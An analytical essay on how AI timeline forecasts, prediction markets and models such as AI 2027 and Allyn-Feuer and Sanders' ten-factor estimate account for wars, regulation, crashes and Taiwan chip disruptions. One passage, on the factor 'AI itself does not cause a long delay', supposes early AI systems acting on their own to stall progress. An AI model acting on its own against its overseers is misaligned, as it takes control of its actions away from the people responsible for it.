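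When AI Impacts and Müller and Bostrom asked about the consequences of HLMI, they told respondents to assume that it will exist at some point. Estimates such as the 2023 survey's median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome are therefore conditional on HLMI arriving. The overall risk is that estimate multiplied by the chance that HLMI arrives.

### Forecasts with no stated condition

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on existential risks for 80 superforecasters, who have strong records on short-range questions, and 89 experts. One question was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence existed by a given date. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the timeline results with the institute, gives these medians:

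| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |

The question was about what would happen, so disruptions counted. The teams' written arguments show that some forecasters considered legislation, a deliberate slowing of progress and sabotage of server farms. One team noted that a war might halt the work but an arms race might speed it up.

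None of this shows how much the forecasts allow for disruption. The superforecasters' remaining 25% covers arrival after 2100, no arrival at all, and the case in which AI arrives but Bostrom isn't convinced. One team named a catastrophe unrelated to AI as the most likely reason for the answer to be no in 2050 or later, but it was arguing for a forecast of 100% by 2050, which leaves no room for such a catastrophe.

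A second question asked for the dates by which an advanced AI system would be 5%, 50% and 95% likely. The superforecasters' medians were 2035, 2060 and 2120. One team reported that its latest forecast was "never", on the grounds that the chance of human extinction over such a long period was above 5%. That answer is correct for someone with that view, because if there is more than a 5% chance that AI never arrives, there is no year by which it is 95% likely. But readers can't tell from the published 2120 that anyone answered "never", because it is a median over forecasters.

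The institute's follow-up survey shows that the definition of general AI can affect forecasts more than the treatment of disruption does. It asked 78 superforecasters for the chance of general AI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor or an equally profound transformation. Their median was 13%, well below the 20.5% that superforecasters had given for 2050 under the Bostrom wording. Neither question excluded disruption. Without the definitions, a reader might think the forecasters had become far more worried about interruptions.

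A February 2026 poll of leading figures in AI safety had no disruption condition either. Its organizers asked when there would be a 50% chance that people had developed AI able to automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. All 59 respondents whose answers became public named a year, between 2027 and 2045, with a median of 2033, so each evidently thinks such AI is at least as likely as not to arrive. The organizers also asked for a 25% date but not a 90% one, so someone who gives "never" a 2% chance and someone who gives it 40% could have answered identically.

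### Metaculus and prediction markets

On the forecasting site Metaculus, people compete for accuracy scores instead of money. Whoever writes a question about a date sets a range, and forecasters can put some of their probability beyond its end. If the event hasn't happened by the last date, the question resolves as later than the range. The probability beyond the end therefore includes both late arrival and never, and the question's result can't distinguish them. The community's median is still meaningful as long as less than half of the probability is beyond the end.

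In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay a fixed amount, such as one dollar, if an event happens. A share in "never" could not pay out, because the exchange could not declare the bet won on any date. Transformative AI could still arrive after a government lifts a ban or a collapsed economy recovers, and failure so far doesn't prove impossibility. Human extinction would settle the question, but no traders would be alive to receive the payout. Markets therefore offer shares in "not by 2030" or "not by 2040" instead, and a trader who believes in "never" has to buy shares for each successive deadline.

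Unless the exchange pays interest on the stakes, prediction markets with distant deadlines overstate the chance that AI will arrive in time. A bet on arrival pays out when AI arrives, but a bet against it pays out only at the deadline. At 4% interest, a dollar paid at the end of 2100 is worth about five cents today, so bets against arrival are worth less to traders than the odds justify.

Catastrophes distort the price in the same direction. Suppose there is a 60% chance that transformative AI arrives by the deadline, a 30% chance that it arrives later, and a 10% chance of a war that prevents it and also destroys the exchange. Traders can collect only in the first two cases, so they will pay 60/90 of a dollar, or 67 cents, for a share that pays $1 if AI arrives by the deadline. A reader would take this for an unconditional forecast of 67%, but it is conditional on the exchange surviving.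 The error reverses if traders expect AI itself to make their winnings worthless, because they will then pay less for the share. Metaculus forecasters face a milder version of both problems, since they won't enjoy their scores after a catastrophe.

Conditional questions could separate the pace of technical progress from the effect of disruptions. A site might ask forecasters for the chance of transformative AI by 2035 if a war over Taiwan begins before 2030, the chance if it does not, and the chance of such a war. Together, the three answers give an unconditional forecast, and readers can inspect each part. Existing platforms have few such questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) expects AI forecasters to make answers easy to get, now that they equal or beat the best people at ordinary questions. But conditional forecasting is first on his list of abilities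 that researchers still need to test.

### Eighteen months of forecasts that were too slow

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, checked a range of forecasts against AI progress over the previous 18 months. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. He found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and that a reader who took their six-month predictions to mean 6 to 18 months would have done well.

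Todd's own forecasts were better than most but still too slow. In March 2025 he argued there was a significant chance of general AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He also projected what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued, and progress was faster than he projected.

The forecasters probably didn't underestimate the gains because they allowed too much for wars and crashes. A forecaster who gave a 5% chance to a disruption that stopped all progress for the whole 18 months would have lowered her average forecast of the gains by only 5%. To halve it, she would have needed to give that disruption a 50% chance. Todd's trend figures made no deduction for disruption, and they also underestimated progress. The forecasters misjudged how fast the technology would improve, and forecasters who assume no disruption can just as easily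 make that mistake.

Forecasters still need to allow for disruption, because 18 months without any is only weak evidence that major disruptions are rare. If they have a 1% chance per year, the chance of 18 months without one is 98.5%. If they have a 5% chance per year, it is still 93%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now put 51.5% on the lower one. Forecasts that correctly allow for rare disruptions will look slightly too slow in ordinary periods like Todd's 18 months, and much too fast in the few periods that contain a disruption.

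His results are a reason to move the technical forecast earlier. That would leave less time for a disruption to come first, making one less likely to do so, unless faster progress itself raises the chance of war or a ban.

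## How timeline models handle disruption

A reader can't tell from a survey answer whether the respondent allowed for a war. Models should be easier to check, because they calculate a date from stated inputs and the reader can see whether war is one of them. The best-known models leave disruption out. Modelers then adjust the results by judgment, mostly for reasons other than disruption.

### From inputs to a date

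Most of these models rely on effective compute. As Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), this is the computing power that goes into training the leading AI system, multiplied by a factor for more efficient algorithms and data. If C(t) is training compute at time t and A(t) is the efficiency factor, effective compute is

E(t) = C(t) × A(t)

C(t) depends on how much developers spend and how much computing a dollar buys. The forecaster also needs R, the effective compute that the milestone requires. Nobody knows R, so she spreads probability over a range of values, and her forecast is the probability that supply has caught up with the requirement:

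F(t) = P(R ≤ E(t))

Suppose the milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, training compute grows fourfold a year, and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows tenfold a year, and the milestone arrives in three years. If a war stops training compute from growing for the first two years while algorithms keep improving, the milestone arrives in 4.2 years, a delay of only 1.2 years. The real delay would probably be longer, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms.

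In this model, a financial crash would affect spending, a blockade would affect the supply of chips, and a law that closed laboratories would affect algorithms as well. The forecaster has to change the inputs to include any of these events.

The curve can level off below 100% even without disruption. If R has a 10% chance of exceeding any level of effective compute the world will ever reach, F(t) never exceeds 90%.

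### Biological anchors and Davidson's takeoff model

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used this approach in her 2020 draft report on biological anchors, which she discussed on AXRP (2021). She based R on the human brain and converted expected progress in algorithms into extra training compute. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts her median at 2050, while Cold Takes puts it closer to 2055.

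Cotra's method compares the cost of a training run with what a developer could afford, so it gives the date when someone could pay for transformative AI. A ban on large training runs would not change that date, and a depression would change it only if the user lowered the assumed growth in spending. The probability can level off below 100% if the necessary training run remains unaffordable, but the remaining probability would reflect technical difficulty rather than war.

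Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model kept the brain-based requirement and added a feedback loop in which AI takes over part of AI research, speeding up further progress. Davidson split the research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to all of them. With his settings, general AI arrived in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and updating the inputs moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from the research group Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median settings.

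The feedback loop in Davidson's model lengthens the delay from a chip shortage, because the shortage slows training and also leaves researchers with weaker AI assistants. But the user has to enter the shortage as an input. Like biological anchors, the model doesn't generate wars or bans at random and count how often they delay transformative AI. Its probability curve stays below 100% only if the training requirement is never met.

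### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, was more explicit about disruption. It estimated when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The forecast assumed no large catastrophe, such as a solar flare, a pandemic or a nuclear war, and no slowdown imposed by governments or chosen by companies. The caption to its main chart also excluded serious supply chain disruption.

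Their simpler method extended the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on its tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds at a given rate. In March 2025 the best public model succeeded 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would need to manage tasks 80,000 times as long, or ten working years. Reaching that length would take about 16 doublings, or about six years at his estimate of 4.5 months per doubling.

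Lifland and Jurkovic also let the doubling time change. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same 16 doublings take about three years, and if each takes 10% more, they take about 14. These figures leave out the model's other adjustments, including faster research as AI improves. The superhuman coder eventually arrives on all three paths. Because every simulated run gets there, however late, the model's curve rises to 100%, and an upper bound of "after 2050" doesn't include "never".

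A second method estimated when AI would master a set of research tasks, then added the time needed to close each remaining gap, such as working without feedback. Finally, Lifland and Jurkovic gave "all-things-considered" forecasts that combined both methods with outside influences, including geopolitics and the economy. The firm FutureSearch contributed the combined view of three professional forecasters. These are the medians, with the middle 80% of each forecast in brackets:

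| | Second method | All things considered |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Lifland later attributed his own gap to an instinct that the model had unknown faults, although a reader could easily take the extra year or two as an allowance for wars and recessions. Jurkovic's upper bound moved earlier, from 2044 to 2040, probably because his first method had given 2033, and any allowance he made for geopolitics was too small to show.

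The *AI 2027* story left out rare events because of how it was written. Lifland told AXRP that a writer who always picks the most likely next month will never include a drastic event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. Over five years, though, the chance of at least one such event is 84%. He thought the team had probably included too few of these events.

### Limits on growth in the newer model

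In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with a fuller model, in which growth in computing power and staff slows as companies run into limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. Lifland expects this slowdown within a few years if AI has not automated much of the work by then. He points out that Anthropic, for example, can't keep tripling its research staff every year into the 2030s.

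Like disruptions, these limits delay arrival, but they affect simulated runs differently. A gradual slowdown in chip production affects every run that lasts long enough to reach it. A war would stop only some runs, so a forecaster can't represent it by slowing growth slightly in all of them.

By August 2026 the group was relying mainly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a simple forecast based on this measure. Daniel Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, expected the excess over 1 to double every five months, and thought full automation of coding would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts full automation in May 2028. The calculation does not allow for any interruption to the doubling.

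The full model also assumes that full automation is possible. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%. If the ceiling were exactly 100%, people would always be better at some important tasks, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls unrealistic. In the model, AI can therefore fall short of full automation only if effective compute stops growing first.

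The August version can also estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. This is the closest any of these models comes to simulating a disruption, but the user has to choose the policy, and the model does not include a probability that governments will adopt it.

### Allowances for unknown errors

The authors all adjust what the model produces. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. (An Automated Coder exists when the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.) His main reasons were that the model probably contained undiscovered mistakes and that a shortage of training data might slow progress. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident of arrival from 2062 to 2085.

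Brendan Halstead made a similar change in August 2026. With his settings, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. He worried that AI's reasoning and alignment might improve more slowly than its technical skill, and he allowed for unknown unknowns, but he didn't mention war, regulation or a crash. He also listed reasons to expect faster progress, including higher investment than the model assumed.

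Halstead's numbers don't look like an allowance for permanent prevention either. To lower the 2030 figure from 70% to 60%, events that permanently prevent transformative AI would need a hazard rate of about 8% a year, if the arrivals they blocked would otherwise have come after about two years on average. The same rate would lower the 2035 figure to about 73%, but Halstead's is 80% because he kept the chance of arrival between 2030 and 2035 at roughly 20 percentage points, as in the model. Temporary delays could produce figures like his by pushing some arrivals from 2029 into the early 2030s, but his forecast assumes no slowdowns.

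An allowance for error should also shrink as a model is tested and improved, but that work doesn't make disruptions such as pandemics any less likely. Lifland made a smaller allowance for the new model than for its predecessor because the team had tested it more thoroughly.

Model errors can run in either direction, whereas disruptions mostly cause delay. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated from a METR report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had given a speedup that large by November less than a 4% chance. Lifland and Halstead had lengthened their timelines in case the model was wrong, but the model had underestimated the speedup.

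A forecaster who wants an unconditional forecast should therefore start from Halstead's 60% and subtract for disruption. If she thinks wars, bans and crashes would block one in ten of the arrivals he expects by 2030, her figure is 54%. His cut from 70% to 60% does not account for those events.

### What the stated conditions cover

The authors admitted in August that they had been unclear about slowdowns, which also affects how to read their older forecasts. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance of no general AI by 2050. At the time, some of the group were assuming no slowdowns and others had hardly considered the question. If his 6% left out bans, his overall probability that general AI never arrives could be higher than 6%.

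The AI Futures Project's forecasters revised their timelines in early 2026 entirely for technical reasons. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited faster growth in the length of tasks that AI could complete, strong new models, and predictions by AI company researchers.

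In August they published these dates for an Automated Coder, now explicitly assuming progress "as fast as is technically feasible":

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland assumed no slowdowns, so his late 90% date mainly reflects doubt about the technology and the model rather than caution about wars and bans. Allowing for such disruptions would push it later. Even an event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 36% chance of happening at least once before October 2070.

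It's unclear which events the condition "technically feasible" excludes. The authors give government intervention to slow AI down as an example. A war that destroyed chip factories would reduce what was feasible, so their forecasts might be meant to include it. A financial crash would leave the technology feasible but nobody willing to pay for it, which suggests the condition excludes crashes. But investment growth in the model can already slow for ordinary commercial reasons, so its "feasible" pace depends on more than engineering.

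The November forecast had a narrower condition, that there would be no "substantial deliberate slowdown". Lifland and colleagues expected SAR in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They stated the condition only beside the SAR forecast, but it presumably applies to both. It rules out a treaty, a legal pause, or an agreement among companies to hold back, but not war or economic collapse. Companies that cut their training budgets because they ran out of money, for example, would not be slowing AI down deliberately. Both forecasts should therefore already include the risks of war and economic collapse.

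The methods behind the November dates do not allow for war. Most extrapolate measures of recent progress and give SAR dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Another uses only the runs of the group's model that match METR's estimate of the current speedup, which gives a median of February 2027. The authors may still have allowed for war when they combined these results.

The omission makes little difference to forecasts for 2027. If a war or crash unrelated to AI had a 5% yearly chance of stopping the work, it would lower a 60% forecast of SAR by the end of that year to about 57%. A war provoked by the approach of SAR could have a larger effect. The deliberate slowdown that the authors excluded probably matters most over such a short period, especially since they are calling for one.

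### Whether conditional forecasts are more informative

The group's call for a pause strengthens the case for leaving pauses out of its forecast. An unconditional forecast would have to include the group's guess about whether its own campaign would succeed. If the group expected success and published a later date, officials might conclude that they had time and didn't need to pause.

A conditional forecast also lets readers add their own estimate of a slowdown, though this is harder than it looks. Imagine 100 possible worlds, 50 of which would get TED-AI before 2028 if nobody interfered. In 20 of those 50, alarming progress leads governments to slow development and delay TED-AI past that date, leaving 30 that still get it before 2028. The forecast for the technically feasible pace is 50%, and the unconditional forecast is 30%. Among the 80 worlds with no slowdown, the chance is 30 in 80,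 or 37.5%.

"Assuming no slowdown" could refer to either the 50% or the 37.5% figure. The second is lower because governments in this example slow AI only in scenarios where it advances fastest, so the absence of a slowdown suggests that progress was less rapid. A reader who multiplies the 50% forecast by the 80% chance of no slowdown gets 40%, which is too high. To get the correct figure of 30%, the reader needs to know that slowdowns happen in the fastest scenarios.

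Many readers never reach this calculation, because they see the date without its condition. The November post is itself titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) gave readers of the news site Defense One the headline that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as next year. "Might" shows that the forecast is uncertain, but not that it depends on nobody deciding to slow down. Defense planners need a forecast that takes such decisions into account.

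Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, reported the 35–65% range but then summarized it as "they predict superintelligence in 2027", which left out the condition and much of the uncertainty. Leaving out the condition did little harm to his argument, which was about the technology. He noted that METR's report covered only the automation of AI research, so it is no evidence that SAR would lead easily to TED-AI. People who expect slower progress often argue that this step depends on outside factors, such as collecting data in other fields. Tadepalli found such a bottleneck plausible but had not thought about it enough to take a side. He also suspected that extra computing power for experiments explained much of Anthropic's speedup.

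The group has had to clarify its forecasts before. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for general AI and that their medians were later. If readers could mistake the year in the title for the median, they were unlikely to remember a condition stated in parentheses.

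Some forecasts keep their conditions. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gave SAR a little under a 50% chance of arriving in 2027 and said he would be surprised if it had not nearly arrived by the end of 2028 "if we do nothing to slow down". He added that timelines would lengthen if companies or governments paced or paused development. Including these conditions takes two more sentences than giving a date alone, and it keeps the advantage that the AI Futures Project wanted from a conditional forecast.

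The wording of the condition also affects whether anyone can check the forecast later. The main text of the November post doesn't define how large a slowdown must be to count as "substantial". If companies delay their training runs by three months and SAR has not arrived by the end of 2027, the forecasters could say their condition wasn't met, while critics could say the forecast failed.

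## An estimate that multiplies in each disruption

Most forecasts that allow for disruption don't quantify it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave each kind of disruption its own probability in a paper for a 2023 essay contest held by Open Philanthropy. They listed ten things that must all go right for transformative AI to arrive by 2043, estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had gone right, and multiplied the estimates to get 0.4%. The contest's judges put the chance at roughly 10 to 45%. A reader who disagrees with the estimate for war can change that one number and recalculate.

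### A strict test and ten factors

The estimate uses the strict test described earlier, which requires AI to be already deployed at scale and doing nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include manual work and set human cost at $25 an hour, which has to cover computing, a share of the training costs and, where the job needs one, a robot body. An AI could match human intelligence and write best-selling books and well-cited scientific papers, but it would still fail the test if it cost too much to run.

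These are their ten factors, with the figures they gave when they repeated the exercise for 2100:

| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the necessary algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI can learn tasks faster than people do | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% | 99% |
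| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a long delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

For 2043, the five technical factors multiply to about 1.1% and the five disruption factors to about 38%, so the technical factors lower the estimate much more. Someone certain that no war, pandemic, depression or law would interfere would still estimate about 1%.

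The lowest factor, running costs, is based on a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. Matching that on 2023 chips would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. They thought a hundred-thousandfold improvement was needed. Better chips would probably provide a tenfold to hundredfold improvement, so the rest had to come from AI that needs far less computation than a brain.

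The 40% chance of fast learning reflects the decades people spend practicing. An AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés, improving after each one, any faster than a human chef can. For chips and power, the estimate averages the chances of meeting needs that range from under 100,000 silicon wafers to over a billion.

### Where the disruption numbers come from

Each disruption factor combines the chance of an event with the chance that it delays transformative AI past the 2043 deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that if transformative AI came by 2043, it would most likely come in the last five years, when even a short delay could make it miss the deadline.

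Their depression estimate is the simplest. In about 200 years of American history, they counted one depression that clearly slowed technology, the one in the 1930s, when patent applications fell by more than 40%. That rate gives about a 10% chance of another in 20 years. They assumed half of such depressions would delay AI long enough to derail it, which leaves a 5% chance of derailment and a 95% chance of avoiding it.

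Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40% and the chance that it would delay AI past the deadline at 75%, which gives a 30% chance of derailment. Most of the 40% came from Taiwan. Six superforecasters had given a median 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years, and the same rate over 15 years gives 36%. Before considering AI, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned toward 30% for an invasion of Taiwan and 10% for a global war. They say they then raised their estimate substantially because AI progress would make war more likely. But if the two wars were independent, the chance of at least one would already be 37%, so they added between 3 and 10 percentage points for AI, depending on how much the two wars overlap.

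The paper includes two pandemic factors of 95% each, one for natural pandemics and one for engineered ones. A published estimate of about 1% a year for a pandemic as bad as the 1918 flu gives an 18% chance over 20 years. The paper cuts this to a 5% chance of derailment, which implies that a little over a quarter of such pandemics would delay AI for long enough. For a severe engineered pandemic, expert forecasts suggested a chance of 2 to 6%. The paper uses 5%, citing one reason to lower the range (some such pandemics would not delay AI past the deadline) and one to raise it (AI will make biotechnology easier to misuse).

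Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give much less support for the other two numbers. They point to technologies that societies have held back, such as nuclear power, human cloning and the editing of human embryos, then "guess" a 70% chance that people won't stall AI. They also guess a 90% chance that early AI systems won't stall it, either by warning people of the danger or by acting on their own. Neither guess separates how likely an intervention is from how long it would last.

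### Whether multiplying ten stages is fair

Multiplying many probabilities produces a low answer even when each is high. Ten probabilities of 90% multiply to 35%, and ten of 80% multiply to 11%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy, because a forecaster can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise the problem themselves, citing Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by treating it as six stages, each with a 50% chance. Someone who has won five stages is probably a strong candidate, so their chance of winning the sixth is higher than 50%.

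They defend the estimate by saying that their probabilities really are conditional, so the 46% for chips and power, for instance, is much higher than it would be in a world without cheap, capable AI. They also offer the 41% for 2100 as proof that the method can produce a high number. It can, but it did so only because they chose much higher inputs for 2100, which doesn't show that their inputs for 2043 are right.

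A harder problem is that success on one factor can make up for failure on another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and cleverer AI can manage with clumsier robots. One critic compared the method to putting the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average at 1 in 32, on the assumption that each number must be above its own average. For normally distributed numbers, the correct answer is 1 in 2. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for some of this, because their 16% for running costs combines a range of computing needs with a range of chip prices, so a good result on one can offset a bad result on the other. But they don't let a very good result on running costs make up for a shortfall in algorithms or learning.

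### The argument over conditional probabilities

The critics also doubted that the disruption factors were properly conditional. The war factor applies to a world that has already expanded chip production enormously. Many of the new factories would presumably be outside Taiwan, so an invasion would do less damage than it would today. The authors called this a great criticism and accepted that they might have relied too much on where chips are made now. Their partial answer was that in an AI boom, chip designers might already be using all the capacity of Taiwan's competitors, and so would have nowhere to move their orders.

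The estimate may also count regulation twice. Strict laws would slow research on algorithms and the construction of data centers, so a world that has met all five technical conditions probably doesn't have strict laws. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that the technical factors describe a world without derailments, and that the disruption factors then give the chance that no derailment occurs. That reading avoids double counting, but they don't apply it consistently. When they estimate the supply of electricity, they mention that "increasingly stringent AI regulations" might confine new power plants to the United States, which is a regulatory delay inside a technical factor.

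The estimate also has a timing problem. If the technical conditions have only a 1% chance of being met by 2043, any success would probably come just before the deadline, leaving almost no time for anything to go wrong afterward. The authors answered that derailments happen on the way to transformative AI, not after it. Yet their reasons for expecting more war and regulation, such as Russia's reaction to an American invention, assume that general AI already exists. They replied that expensive general AI would come well before the cheap, widespread kind. If so, the extra risk applies only to the years between the two, and a forecaster shouldn't spread it over all twenty years.

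None of this changes the headline estimate much. Setting the war factor to 100% raises the estimate only from 0.4% to 0.6%. This matters more to someone who wants to use the war factor in another forecast.

### Events that would speed AI up

The ten factors include depressions and wars that delay AI, but leave out booms and wars that hasten it. A conflict over Taiwan might lead governments to fund AI as they once funded the space race, particularly if the fighting began early enough for the money to have an effect. One critic guessed that an invasion had a 20% chance of making transformative AI by 2043 more likely.

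Even small probabilities for such events raise the estimate considerably, because they apply to the 99% of worlds that are otherwise off track. Suppose an international race, a scientific breakthrough by an expensive early AI, and an economic boom each have a 5% chance of bringing transformative AI in before the deadline. The chance that at least one does so is 14%, which raises the overall estimate from 0.4% to more than 14%. At 1% each, the estimate is still about 3%.

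Those percentages may be too generous. If the technical factors are right, in most scenarios transformative AI misses the deadline by decades, and a boom would rarely make up so much time. But the authors conceded that including accelerating events leads to much higher numbers, and that they had given such events no explicit probability. They also said it was reasonable to disagree with them about a war over Taiwan.

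### Which technical factors have dated

The two software factors are now the most outdated. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as having little ability to plan or reflect, and they doubted that AI would speed up its own development before it was cheap and better than people. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2026 that AI was already speeding up both software engineering and AI research. The 60% estimate for algorithms is now far too low for work done on a computer.

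The 40% estimate for fast learning was doubtful even at the time. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had gone from random play to beating the best players in three days, and once one copy of an AI has learned a skill, every copy can have it. Slow learning is still something of a concern for physical work with slow feedback, such as teaching children to swim, because a robot can't practice with a million children at once.

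The 16% for running costs had also begun to look too low by 2023, when GPT-4 could write many kinds of text for much less than $25 an hour. If driving uses about 1% of the brain, the brain estimate implies that a self-driving car needs 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations per second, but a critic put the figure for existing cars at around 10¹⁴. The authors thought this was an excellent argument, though they noted that the cars still coped badly with unfamiliar places. They also acknowledged that a brain estimate 10 to 100 times lower would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%.

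Progress in software doesn't determine the factor for robots or the one for chips and power. The robot factor requires about 40 million new robots a year, enough to do a substantial share of the world's manual work. A forecaster who set the first three factors to 100% and left these two unchanged would get a technical estimate of 28% for 2043, and 10% after disruption. That is a drop of 17 percentage points, compared with less than one in the original calculation.

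### Reusing the disruption factors

Multiplying a modern forecast by 38% would be a mistake, because the factors cover about 20 years and assume that transformative AI arrives near the end of that period. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who expect it within five or ten years to lower their estimates of the derailment risks substantially.

The factors for war, pandemics and depressions can be roughly scaled down for shorter periods. Together, they leave a 60% chance of avoiding derailment over 20 years, which is equivalent to a hazard rate of about 2.6% a year. Suppose a technical forecast gives a 60% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, spread evenly over that time. If it arrives in that period, it does so after two and a half years on average, so the risk of disruption lowers the forecast from 60% to about 56%. Using the 20-year factors unchanged would lower it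 to 36%.

Even the 56% is approximate. A shorter delay is enough to miss a closer deadline, so more than 75% of severe wars might count. But a milestone such as SAR needs no robots and far fewer chips than replacing much of the world's labor, so some wars that would delay transformative AI under this strict definition would not delay SAR. The underlying event rates are easier to reuse than the finished factors. A forecaster can replace the 40% chance of severe war over 20 years with a current estimate, then decide how long each kind of war would delay her milestone.

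The regulation factor doesn't scale with time in the same way. Governments would be reacting to the approach of powerful AI, which could happen in 2027 as easily as in 2042, although a faster approach would give them less time to agree. Whether to use the factor depends on the technical forecast. A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown, like the AI Futures Project's forecast of SAR in 2027, needs a separate estimate for regulation if it is used to predict what will actually happen. Multiplying by 70% would lower a 60% forecast to 42%. That is a large change to base on a guess two people made in 2023 about a deadline 20 years away.

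## War over Taiwan and shocks to the chip supply

Most of the war risk in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate came from Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes nearly all the chips that train leading AI systems. A blockade or invasion could stop those chips from leaving the island. The resulting delay to transformative AI would depend on how long the chips already in data centers last, how soon other factories could replace Taiwan's, and how much researchers could do with the compute they had.

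### Where AI chips come from

A designer, usually Nvidia, sends TSMC the pattern for a chip, and TSMC prints it onto silicon in a fabrication plant, or fab. Advanced packaging then joins the chip to fast memory. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of weak points in the supply chain, puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at about 90%. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory.

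The same study puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic chip fabrication at 92%, but its source dates from 2021. Insurance Journal (2026) puts the share at 62% of the most advanced logic chips, probably because it counts a wider range of products. For AI chips alone, the higher figure is closer to the truth. TSMC's plants in Taiwan handle nearly all leading-edge fabrication and packaging, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026).

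TSMC's main site outside Asia is in Arizona, where its first fab began making 4-nanometer chips, including some for Nvidia, in early 2025. Chen reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) that TSMC was due to move equipment into the second fab in late 2026 and the third in September 2027. TSMC wants the second fab to make chips in volume on its newer 3-nanometer process in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). TSMC began building the fifth fab on December 4 and has not announced a production date for it.

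TSMC's Arizona fab already supplies Apple with 100 million chips a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). That number is a poor guide to AI chip supply, because phone chips are far smaller than data center chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also noted in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (August 2025) that chips made in Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging before customers could use them. They thought the United States was unlikely to gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

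### The chips already installed

Losing Taiwan would leave existing data centers running but stop their growth, which has been very fast. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper on agreements to pause AI, assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, roughly as fast as the compute used to train AI models has grown. At that rate, about three quarters of the world's AI compute is less than a year old.

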